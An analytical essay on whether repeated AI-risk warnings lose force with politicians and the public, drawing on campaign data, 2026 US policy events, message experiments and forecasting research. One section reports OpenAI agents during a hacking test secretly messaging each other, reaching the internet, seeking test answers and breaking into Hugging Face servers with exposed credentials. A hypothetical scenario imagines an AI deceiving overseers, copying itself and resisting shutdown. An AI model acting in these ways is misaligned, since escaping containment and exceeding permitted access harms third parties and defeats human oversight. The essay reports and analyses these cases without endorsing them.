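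She kept hearing the same objections. If she opened by saying that AI poses an extinction risk, she expected to hear "How so?" Some politicians suspected that technology executives were exaggerating the danger to attract investment. Others had seen too little of what AI can do to feel alarmed, and one assistant told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop anything too dangerous. Others, more defeatist, asked how a government that couldn't keep videos of suicides off the internet could control something so powerful.

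These are requests for a mechanism, doubts about the messenger and doubts that anything would work, not complaints about repetition. García Martínez got further by showing politicians the 2023 statement and its list of signatories, then explaining why such people were worried. So the standard example of a generic warning was still useful two years later for introducing her case to politicians.

She then asked each politician to support ControlAI's campaign publicly, and one in three agreed. By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatories, as lgonza reports in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* Their statement refers to the risk of extinction, describes superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as a threat to national security and calls for binding regulation. About 48.5 per cent of the politicians who hadn't supported the campaign before a meeting signed after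 it. The House of Lords debated the subject twice. Eleven MPs from three parties backed an amendment that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency, though the Commons had not yet considered it.

The rise from one in three to nearly one in two is the opposite of what fatigue would produce. However, the two figures cover different politicians, and ControlAI's staff had been improving their presentation. García Martínez also says she followed up "relentlessly" and nobody got angry, but she adds that British parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time.

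These accounts come from campaigners and have no control group. García Martínez worked for ControlAI, while lgonza and a co-author belong to an allied organisation and declare the conflict of interest. They compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, including Zero Hour, a climate campaign that won the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years. But those campaigns covered different subjects and asked for different commitments, so the comparison can't show how many politicians would have signed without a briefing. Politicians who accept an invitation to discuss extinction are also presumably more open to the idea than those who don't.

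Most signatories were also backbenchers, who risk little by signing a statement. Ministers, who would have to put it into practice, hear mainly from the AI industry and its supporters. Official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 list at least 530 meetings between ministers and these groups, and about one with ControlAI.

### Washington in 2026

American politicians were discussing catastrophe before the summer's incidents. In April 2026 a House subcommittee met with AI executives and academics, shortly after Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities. Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), published by the office of Rep. Dave Min. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think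 it's going to kill us", but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Maxwell Frost, a Democrat from Florida, was worried because he had no faith that Congress would adopt even sensible safeguards.

OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter from AI company employees. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours of Jacob Coxon's resignation in September. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Lichtenberg considers the political response faster and more bipartisan than after any of the four earlier warnings he compares.

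Politicians tired of warnings about AI would probably not have responded that way. But Cruz's remark committed him to nothing, and the summer's incidents, anger about data centres and the approaching midterm elections also helped the warning get attention. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* links congressional attention to AI with cyberattacks carried out by AI systems.

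Senator Bernie Sanders went much further than Cruz. On 23 September he and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty that *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (Global News, 2026) compares with those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

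Trump rejected new AI guardrails in mid-September. He said that he was a sufficient guardrail himself and that efforts to limit AI were part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to the Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Yet at the end of the month he signed an accord with the heads of leading AI companies, who promised to monitor what their models can do, work with outside auditors and set up an independent committee to oversee the monitoring. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding".

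On 4 October he created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force with 120 days to make recommendations. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force is considering whether to make AI companies report incidents. Clayton gave an example, described in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), in which AI agents from Anthropic submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. The example fits Meyer's account of what officials act on, because the harm, though very small compared with extinction, had already happened, had affected the government, and could be addressed with an obvious step, a reporting rule.

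The task force must also report on the consequences of excessive regulation. Some Democrats doubted that it would achieve anything. Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or be a public-relations exercise, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

The companies kept issuing warnings. On 30 November Dario Amodei published an essay announcing that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using a new model for research on improving later models. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that others in the industry quickly attacked Amodei's proposal for a legal limit on how fast AI may build its successors. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. The day after, Amazon's founder,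 Jeff Bezos, announced a large new model that anyone could download and modify. A senator looking to the industry for guidance that week would have received mixed signals.

On 2 December, Senator Sanders told the Senate that AI was "a national emergency", quoting Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Evan Hubinger. He also appealed to his colleagues' interest in re-election. Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech* reports his claim that 46 of 47 communities had voted to halt or limit new data centres. His bill had not become law, and he planned to reintroduce it in January, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

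By early December the companies in the accord had promised to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and they wanted the independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027. Trump still didn't share the fears of catastrophe and insisted that nobody could hold AI back, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report.

### The sceptics' case

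Some policy experts think officials are right to discount these warnings. James A. Lewis makes this case in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. He calls AI the latest in a series of panics, all of them mistaken. In 1964 a magazine announced an age of famine, but obesity became common instead. In the early 1970s writers thought the Earth could not support 4 billion people, but it now has 8 billion. In his view, only nuclear weapons have threatened humanity's existence, and audiences learnt from films about nuclear war to expect the same of other technologies. Companies and commentators have since found that predictions of doom attract attention, so they keep making them.

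Lewis's list proves less than he thinks, because he chose only predicted disasters that did not happen. It includes a pundit's 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, which Lewis counts as a false alarm because COVID-19 killed 7 million in three years. A health minister who ignored that prediction would still have made a terrible mistake.

Lewis is more convincing about the harm of acting on a false warning. He argues that rules based on exaggerated fear would hold back economic growth, hurt poor people more than elites, and distract governments from problems he considers real, such as helping people move from old jobs to new ones and sharing the wealth that automation creates. If he is right about the danger, a law that threatens researchers with 20 years in prison would do serious harm and prevent nothing. Sanders replies that he "would rather be safe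 than sorry", but that answers Lewis only if the precaution would do little harm or the danger is reasonably likely. Officials have to estimate both the harm and the likelihood, and a generic warning doesn't help them do that.

### Fatigue, disbelief or opposing interests

Lewis begins his essay with "Another week, another story". He sounds tired of the warnings, but his reasons for rejecting them would apply equally to the first warning. An official who uses the same words may be tired of the warnings, may never have believed the claim, or may believe it but dislike the remedy.

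Weariness doesn't explain Trump's response well. In about three weeks he denounced the warnings, signed an accord prompted by the same worries and set up a task force, so the warnings plainly had his attention. Disbelief is consistent with what he has said about catastrophe. Opposing interests are consistent with his choice of measures that put little burden on the industry, and with his often repeated aim of staying ahead of China. Disbelief and opposing interests are hard to separate, because a politician who would lose a lot by believing a warning has a motive to doubt it. Trump may also have accepted the accord because he was worried about hacking by AI systems but not about extinction.

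Surveys by Hatz and colleagues suggest that interests or political principles strongly influence officials' support for AI regulation. Republican and Democratic officials had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats consistently favored regulation more. If disbelief were the main obstacle to regulation, the parties should have differed more about the risks. However, the surveys covered local officials in 2022 and 2023, and few of the questions were about catastrophe.

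Frost believed the danger was serious and wanted Congress to act, but he doubted that it could. His remark suggests that some legislators may give up for this reason, and from outside they would look the same as legislators who had stopped listening.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by adapting Schiff and Schiff's experiment. As in the test of public fatigue described earlier, they would randomly vary how many AI warnings each office received before a final message. They could also randomly vary what that message requested, such as support for incident reporting or for a pause in development. Offices that are tired of the subject should ignore both requests, while offices worried about the cost should respond to the first and avoid the second. To identify legislators who never believed the warning, researchers could confidentially survey them about how likely they think a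 catastrophe is.

Incidents are a less reliable way to tell fatigue from scepticism. Politicians paid more attention after the events of summer 2026, but this could be because new evidence persuaded sceptics or because the events frightened people who had tired of warnings.

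## Do specific harms, real incidents and vivid stories persuade better than general warnings?

There is some evidence that people respond better to specific warnings about AI than to general ones, but the measured advantage is small. Also, the most direct test of AI campaign messages compared warnings about different dangers, rather than vague and specific warnings about the same danger.

A warning can be specific about the harm, the victims, the mechanism or the evidence but vague about the rest. The wordings below are illustrations.

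| Part | General wording | Specific wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | AI could bring catastrophe. | Patients in intensive care could die. |
| Victims | Thousands of people would suffer. | Ana, who is 34 and on a ventilator, would stop breathing. |
| Mechanism | AI could get out of control. | An AI system could copy itself to outside computers and disable a hospital's network. |
| Evidence | Many experts are worried. | In July 2026 AI agents broke into another company's servers during a test. |

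No published experiment seems to have varied all four of harm, victims, mechanism and evidence. Trippenbach and colleagues compared harms. Ward and colleagues' *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* compared one victim with many. AI Impacts' survey *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* compared arguments, many of which describe a mechanism. The focus groups in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) heard different evidence in different rounds.

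### Jobs and children against extinction

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling. A message scored zero if people picked it as the most compelling about as often as the least compelling.

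Jobs ranked first, and the three messages about children also did very well, with little difference between them. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

This method shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them would work. The scores could be the same whether the jobs message would get 60 people in 1,000 to sign a petition and the extinction message 50, or only 6 and 0, because most people could pick the jobs message in both cases. One theme had to come last even if all six would have moved people to act. The survey also had no comparison group that read nothing, and people were only predicting what would make them act.

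The result also doesn't show that specific warnings persuade better. Job loss and extinction differ in familiarity, perceived likelihood and how soon they might happen, and a warning about either can be vague or detailed. To isolate the effect of specificity, the researchers would have needed a vague and a detailed version of each message. They varied the style within themes, using stories in some messages and appeals to consensus in others, and concluded that theme mattered more than style. One of the worst-performing messages was a very short personal story: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore."

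Trippenbach and colleagues' organisations, the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, are advocacy groups. They ran the test with the agency Blue State and chose the 18 messages. Someone who believed in extinction warnings might have written better ones. The researchers say that 18 messages cover very little of what a campaign could say.

A campaigner who switches from extinction to jobs is giving a different warning, not a more specific version of the same one. The switch may be good politics, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how to warn people about a catastrophe.

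Better evidence of how much describing a specific harm changes people's views, compared with saying nothing, comes from a different subject. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a short text about AI's energy use and emissions, one about its environmental benefits, or nothing. On a scale from −100 to 100, people who read about the harm rated AI's effect on the environment 29 points lower than people who read nothing, but their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies was only about 5 points higher. Like Trippenbach and colleagues, Brodeur and colleagues did not compare the specific text with a vague warning.

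### One victim, many victims or the reader

Ward and colleagues came closer to isolating one part of specificity by keeping the danger the same and changing how they presented the victims. They wrote two stories about each of four risks: biased facial recognition, deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings), harmful chatbots and the use of AI to design chemical weapons. One story followed an individual victim, and the other gave statistics on the scale of the problem. Each of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one story and reported their concern about AI risks before and after. Concern rose whichever story people read, but it rose more after a story about one person.

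The single-victim story had a small advantage of 0.06 points on the study's measure of concern. The standard error was about half that, so the true difference could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. Participants also rated how vivid the story was and how controllable the risk seemed. In the researchers' model, vividness accounted for 0.04 of the 0.06 points and perceived control for almost none. The remainder was too small to distinguish from zero, and Ward and colleagues concluded that a single victim raises concern by making the risk vivid. That is plausible, but they didn't assign vividness at random, so people who were alarmed by a story for some other reason may have called it vivid afterwards.

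The most compelling story, about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was also the only hypothetical one. The others came from news reports. This suggests that a story need not be true to be compelling, which matters for existential risk because nobody has died of it and any individual victim has to be invented. It doesn't prove that fiction works better than fact, since readers may have found the story compelling because nerve agents are frightening.

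A story about a single victim may also persuade some audiences more than others. "Compassion fade" is the tendency to feel less for victims as their number grows. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* reports that it occurred only among people who weren't environmentalists. If the same is true of AI, stories about one person would be most useful for reaching readers who don't already care about the subject, while committed activists would respond as well to statistics.

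A warning can also tell a story in which the reader is the victim. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built an AI system that asks people about their lives and then helps them write a story in which a policy failure affects them personally. In an experiment with 1,007 people, some wrote about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to medical training. Others read a story about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy, or wrote about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. A second experiment, with 894 people, used a scenario about a cyberattack on satellites.

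In both experiments, the personal story made the risk feel closer than the ready-made one did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Its effect on policy attitudes was less consistent, with an advantage over the ready-made story of 0.54 standard deviations for satellite security but only 0.16 for science funding. On science funding, it did not do significantly better than writing about something irrelevant. Neither experiment was about AI risk, and spending six minutes writing a story takes more effort than reading one.

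In the science-funding experiment, participants who were more familiar with the subject also responded less, and their attitudes hardly changed. Vivid detail may therefore do little to win back people who have heard many AI warnings. But like the Harvard audience described earlier, these participants may have had less to learn.

### Explaining how it would happen

The AI Impacts survey comes closest to testing the mechanism. The researchers measured how compelling members of the American public found various arguments that AI is dangerous, and how much each argument changed their estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Estimates rose most after arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, including the spread of catastrophic tools and the speed of change. Arguments about dangerous new AI agents came next, and the argument from expert opinion came last.

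That counts against the 2023 extinction statement, which relies on its signatories. However, García Martínez found the statement useful when she also explained their reasons. The survey isn't strong evidence either way. AI Impacts calls it a "casual little survey", and the average rating of every argument, including a control argument, fell between 2 and 3.

Still, its result fits with others. In the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, weapons of mass destruction scored better than existential risk. Ward and colleagues' most compelling story was about a chemical weapon. In Quinnipiac's September poll, more people were concerned about humans using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own. People seem to accept the idea of an AI catastrophe more easily when humans cause it, perhaps because everyone already knows that people build weapons and make reckless decisions. A researcher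 who mainly fears losing control of AI can't honestly talk about weapons instead, but could begin with the human decisions that would let an AI system escape, such as a company's decision to rush its tests.

Arguments for AI risk also draw counterarguments. One reader of AI Impacts' results remarked that adding counterarguments reversed the effect on people's estimates, and suggested following each one with a response. At the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied, Soares could answer objections, such as that language models learn from human writing and so may be better at interpreting human values. Estimates of the risk still rose. People also became more confident in their estimates, especially those who had heard little about the subject before, whose confidence rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

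The Harvard audience had chosen to come, while AI Impacts surveyed the general public, so the opportunity to reply may not explain the difference. The event also had no comparison group that heard a bare warning of extinction. Even so, explaining a mechanism gives critics something to attack, and anyone who does so should expect to have to defend it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The most important new evidence for AI warnings in 2026 came from an accident. The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses, and it meant to keep them off the internet.

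According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents (copies of a model that each work through a task on their own) found a way to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. Some began looking for the test's answers on other companies' systems. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had exposed publicly. Over the next few days the agents took control of some of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Most already had the correct answers to their tasks, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

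Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and published its first account the next day (OpenAI, 2026). It later called the incident a "warning shot".

OpenAI could have acted sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages and using the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in July didn't know how significant this was. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging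 Face* (2026). Outsiders therefore rely mainly on OpenAI for what they know about the missed signs in May and June.

The incident is strong evidence that a developer can lose control of its systems during a test, since no person told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but it is weak evidence that AI will try to harm people. OpenAI said the models were only trying to solve the test, and Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's own report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". People who fear a catastrophe would answer that an AI system doesn't need to be malicious to do great damage. That is reasonable, but it is an argument about future systems that the break-in alone doesn't settle.

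### Replacing famous names with an incident

Engagious, a focus group firm, happened to be testing messages on AI risk while the details of the break-in were coming out. It was looking for a persuasive case for regulating AI. It held one round on 28 and 29 July 2026 and another on 13 and 20 August, with conservative and liberal men and women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each passage.

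In July the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard it before, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

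The material around the story also helped. The script that worked began with current problems, including jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to the Hugging Face story and finally to future catastrophes. Engagious had expected current worries to be enough to make catastrophe believable, and hadn't foreseen that people would also need a real example.

Several things weaken this evidence. Focus groups are small, participants can influence one another, and Engagious gives neither the number of people in each group nor their dial scores. It also made other changes between the rounds. In the August script, it acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which participants received much better. Either change could have made listeners more receptive to the rest of the script.

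In the swap, Engagious both removed the executives, whom conservatives didn't find convincing, and added an incident. To separate the effects of these changes, researchers could randomly assign people to four scripts: one with only the executives, one with only the incident, one with both and one with neither. Brodeur and colleagues did vary the messenger separately and found almost no difference between a scientist and a journalist, though neither is an executive with a product to sell.

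In YouGov's polling, conservatives were no more concerned about AI ending humanity in September 2026 than in 2023, even though the break-in had been public for weeks. If the story persuades conservatives as well as Engagious thinks, most of them probably hadn't heard it, just as most of Engagious' participants hadn't. News coverage alone may not reach them. Engagious' groups also heard the story while it was new, so their reactions don't show how people would respond to hearing it for the tenth time.

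*The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion even though its subject was mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to the pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki that every schoolchild had seen, and to many people's own memories of bombed cities. If they are right, people can take a warning of mass destruction seriously once something smaller but similar has happened. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody, so it is a far weaker precedent than Hiroshima.

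### When detail makes a story less likely

Extra detail can make a scenario more convincing, but it also makes the scenario less probable. In the hospital example from the table, suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an AI system will deceive the people overseeing it. If it does, the listener sees a 40 per cent chance that it copies itself to outside computers. If it copies itself, there is a 50 per cent chance that it resists shutdown, and if it resists, a 20 per cent chance that it disables hospital networks and patients die. The chance of the whole story is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 2 per cent, even though none of the steps seems far-fetched.

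This follows from the conjunction rule, which says that two things can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen. The hospital story therefore can't be more likely than the general claim that an AI system will escape control and kill people somehow. If the hospital story and four other ways this could happen each have a 2 per cent chance, and no two of them can happen together, the general claim has a 10 per cent chance of being true. A listener who believes the hospital story but dismisses the general claim has wrongly judged the story to be more likely.

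The mistake can also weaken the warning later. Suppose a critic shows that hospitals can safely run without their networks. The probability of the overall danger then falls from 10 to 8 per cent, but someone who was worried only because of the hospital story may decide that no danger remains. Warners can reduce this risk by saying that the scenario is one of several and by also giving the probability of the general danger.

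Real evidence doesn't have this drawback. The Hugging Face break-in has already happened, so mentioning it doesn't add another event that must occur for the warning to be right. It can also make the general claim more probable. Suppose a listener is undecided between a warner who had put the chance of such a break-in by the end of 2026 at 50 per cent and a sceptic who had put it at 10 per cent. By the rule used earlier for false alarms, the listener's confidence in the warner should rise from 50 per cent to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 per cent. This confidence applies to the warner's judgement about whether companies can contain their systems. A sceptic about extinction may also have expected the break-in, and would then lose no credibility.

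Warners who want to be specific therefore have a reason to describe real events before adding imagined steps. Imagined detail also doesn't always convince people. Trippenbach and colleagues think the scenario *AI 2027* felt unrealistic to the public because people find exponential growth hard to grasp, though they didn't test this.

### Rare harms that come easily to mind

True stories can also mislead people about how common a harm is. A report of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot reads much the same whether one or a thousand of 100 million users have died this way. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, may lead people to think such deaths are more common than they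 are. They still consider such stories relevant for getting AI onto the political agenda, "regardless of how common they may be".

That approach is risky for anyone who wants people to trust them for years. A reader who later learns that the harm is rare may feel misled, even if every word of the story was true. The approach could also lead governments to focus on the best-known harm instead of the worst. Ward and colleagues raise a similar worry in a footnote, that the television series *Chernobyl* may have gone too far in making people afraid of nuclear power.

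But the availability heuristic also makes people underestimate dangers that have never occurred, because no example comes to mind. A vivid story about an AI catastrophe may correct that mistake or make people overestimate the danger, depending on how likely the catastrophe really is, which readers can't learn from the story. Giving the probability alongside the story could help. Ward and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this, because each person read either about a victim or about the statistics.

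### From jobs to catastrophe

Many people who want campaigns about jobs and children also worry about catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger over everyday harms will lead to laws that also protect against extreme ones. After a series of suicides linked to chatbots, for example, a government might require companies to test models before release and let independent auditors inspect them. The same rules could later help catch a model capable of escaping. They compare this to environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy.

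They admit this isn't automatic. Politicians might settle for age limits on chatbots or a symbolic ban. Even the winning theme may produce less pressure than its score suggests. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw losing one to AI as a political issue, and often thought retraining was up to them.

A little evidence suggests that concern about one harm can spread to another. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, people who had read about AI's energy use also rated its effect on humanity about 10 points lower than people who had read nothing. But the researchers asked about environmental regulation rather than measures against catastrophe. Engagious found that participants supported its proposed safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which suggests that campaigners may not need concern to spread. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about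 catastrophe didn't reduce concern about present harms, so a campaign could probably talk about both.

Whether concern about jobs would help prevent a catastrophe depends on which law it produces. Mandatory independent testing might catch a dangerous model before release, but even a good retraining scheme for workers who lose their jobs to AI would not help prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

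## Does it help to state a warning so that it could be proved wrong?

Stating a warning so that it could be proved wrong probably helps people judge whom to trust. But no published experiment seems to have tested whether falsifiable AI warnings hold people's attention better than vague ones when the warnings are repeated. The case for falsifiable warnings is therefore an inference from research on credibility. People trust advisers less after seeing their confident claims fail, and trust may affect whether they listen next time.

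### Turning a vague warning into a forecast

No outcome could prove the warning "AI could soon be catastrophic" wrong. For people to be able to check a warning, its author has to state the event, the deadline, the probability, any conditions the forecast depends on, and who will judge the result. The table adds these one at a time. Its wording and the 10 per cent figure are illustrations.

| Part added | Wording | What people could still dispute |
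|---|---|---|
| None | AI could soon be catastrophic. | Almost everything |
| Event | AI agents could soon carry out a cyberattack that leaves a million people without electricity for a day. | When "soon" ends |
| Deadline | By 31 December 2028, AI agents could carry out such an attack. | Whether "could" means 1 per cent or 60 per cent |
| Probability | There is a 10 per cent chance that AI agents will carry out such an attack by 31 December 2028. | Whether the forecast still counts if governments act to prevent the attack |
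| Conditions | The same, provided that no US law makes outside testers check AI models' hacking abilities before release. | Whether AI agents or human hackers were responsible |
| Judge | The same, with three named security researchers deciding by 30 June 2029 from published investigations. | The researchers' judgement |

If Congress passes such a law, the forecast counts as neither right nor wrong. The warner doesn't have to argue afterwards that the warning prevented the disaster, as programmers did about Y2K. But a vague condition, such as "unless governments act responsibly", would let the warner explain away any result.

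People often don't specify who will judge whether a warning came true. The dated warning given earlier, about an AI system copying itself out of its developer's control, had an event, a deadline and a probability. But if the event happened, the developer might be the only one who knew, and would have reasons to keep quiet.

A specific event is also less likely than a general one, as the conjunction rule implies. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, accepts this drawback in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) because he thinks working through specific hypotheses is valuable even when any one of them is unlikely. But the result of a specific warning applies only to the event it names. If 2028 ends without a blackout, people will have learnt something about AI and power grids but very little about AI and biological weapons.

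### What "a serious possibility" meant

In March 1951, American intelligence officials wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to write the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

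They could agree on the phrase because it didn't commit them to anything. It also protected them whether or not the attack came, because they had called it serious but only possible. Kent thought writers look for such expressions, consciously or not, because they seem definite but spare the writer responsibility. An executive who says AI "could" end humanity has the same protection.

Kent tried to fix the meaning of the words. His first list had 11 degrees of likelihood, but intelligence was never exact enough to justify such fine distinctions, so he settled on five. "Almost certain" meant about 93 per cent, give or take 6, and "probable" meant about 75 per cent, give or take 12. Below an even chance, "probably not" meant about 30 per cent and "almost certainly not" about 7 per cent.

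Many of Kent's colleagues laughed at the scheme or ignored it, and one told him that he was giving language a false precision. Kent admitted that his opponents had one very good argument, that many readers want only the general idea and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer expresses it. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's survey of intelligence readers, partly supports this argument. It found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other expressions. These people read estimates for a living, so newspaper readers are unlikely to agree more on the meaning of "could" or "a real risk".

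Numbers are especially useful for serious but unlikely dangers. Kent noticed that if an analyst calls a 30 per cent chance "improbable", readers take it less seriously than the analyst intended. Many estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are around 30 per cent or lower.

Kent also defended the vague word "possible". When an analyst knows that something important could happen but has no basis for giving odds, he thought it was honest to call it "possible", with no adjective, so that readers would make contingency plans. Someone who believes that nobody can put a number on extinction from AI could make the same argument. But Kent added that this might fail if the writer had already "dulled" the reader with many unimportant possibilities. That is close to the claim that generic warnings wear out an audience, though he based it on experience and didn't test it.

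### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is a common way to grade forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose three people warn of a catastrophe every year for five years, and none comes. One gives it a 10 per cent chance each year and scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 a year. Another gives it a 90 per cent chance and scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 a year. The third says only that a catastrophe "could happen", and can't be scored because there is no number to put into the formula.

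A sceptic who gave the catastrophe no chance scores a perfect 0, only 0.01 better than the forecaster who gave it 10 per cent. The gap should be small because a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about a rare event.

A single catastrophe can reverse the ranking of the sceptic and the 10 per cent forecaster. If it comes in the sixth year, the 10 per cent forecaster averages 0.14 over the six years and the sceptic 0.17. The 90 per cent forecaster has by far the worst average, 0.68, despite having given the catastrophe the highest probability.

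The Brier score also discourages exaggeration. A warner who believes the chance is 10 per cent and says so should expect an average score of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. Saying 50 per cent to get more attention raises the expected score to 0.25, but saying zero raises it only to 0.10. The score therefore barely penalises someone who ignores a rare danger, so it is a poor guide to whose advice to follow when the danger is enormous.

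If a warning of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to confirm it, so people who give such warnings can build a track record only by predicting earlier events, such as the escape in the dated warning.

### Advisers who turn out to be wrong

In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues had people compare a confident and an unconfident witness to a car accident. According to the British Psychological Society, participants at first found the confident witness more credible, but favoured the unconfident one after learning that both had been mistaken about what they were doing earlier that day. In later experiments with witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that credibility depended on calibration, meaning how well a person's confidence matches their accuracy.

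Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested this with 184 people, mostly students, who guessed strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. After each guess, participants saw a fictional adviser's estimate and could change their answer. The adviser claimed to be about 95 per cent sure for some participants and about 30 per cent sure for others. For the first five photographs the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learnt the true weight each time.

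Confidence raised accurate advisers' average credibility rating from 3.67 to 4.00 and lowered inaccurate advisers' average rating from 2.84 to 2.23. But it made no significant difference to how far participants followed an adviser. They followed inaccurate advisers less than accurate ones.

In a second experiment, with 377 people, the researchers varied whether participants could find out if the adviser was right. Those who received no feedback moved 93 per cent of the way from their own guess towards a confident adviser's estimate, compared with 60 per cent for an unconfident one. The adviser's accuracy made no difference, since they could not see it. Other participants could give up a lottery ticket to get feedback, and confident advisers were again more persuasive. Among people with a confident adviser, 35 per cent did so at least once, compared with 53 per cent of those with an unconfident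 one.

Most people who hear AI warnings are more like the participants who got no feedback, or had to pay for it. Nobody tells them afterwards which forecasts failed, and finding out takes effort. If the results carry over, a confident warner can persuade people for years without being right, and the warner's confidence may discourage them from checking. Published records of dated forecasts would make checking easier.

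The participants saw five errors within minutes, though, and the advisers were strangers with no cause to promote. The participants also had to look at the advice, so the experiments measured credibility and persuasion but couldn't measure whether people stop listening. Every adviser named a single ten-pound range, so the researchers varied the advisers' confidence but not their precision. The results are therefore a reason to avoid claiming near certainty, but not to avoid dates and numbers, since a dated forecast of 10 per cent is precise without being confident.

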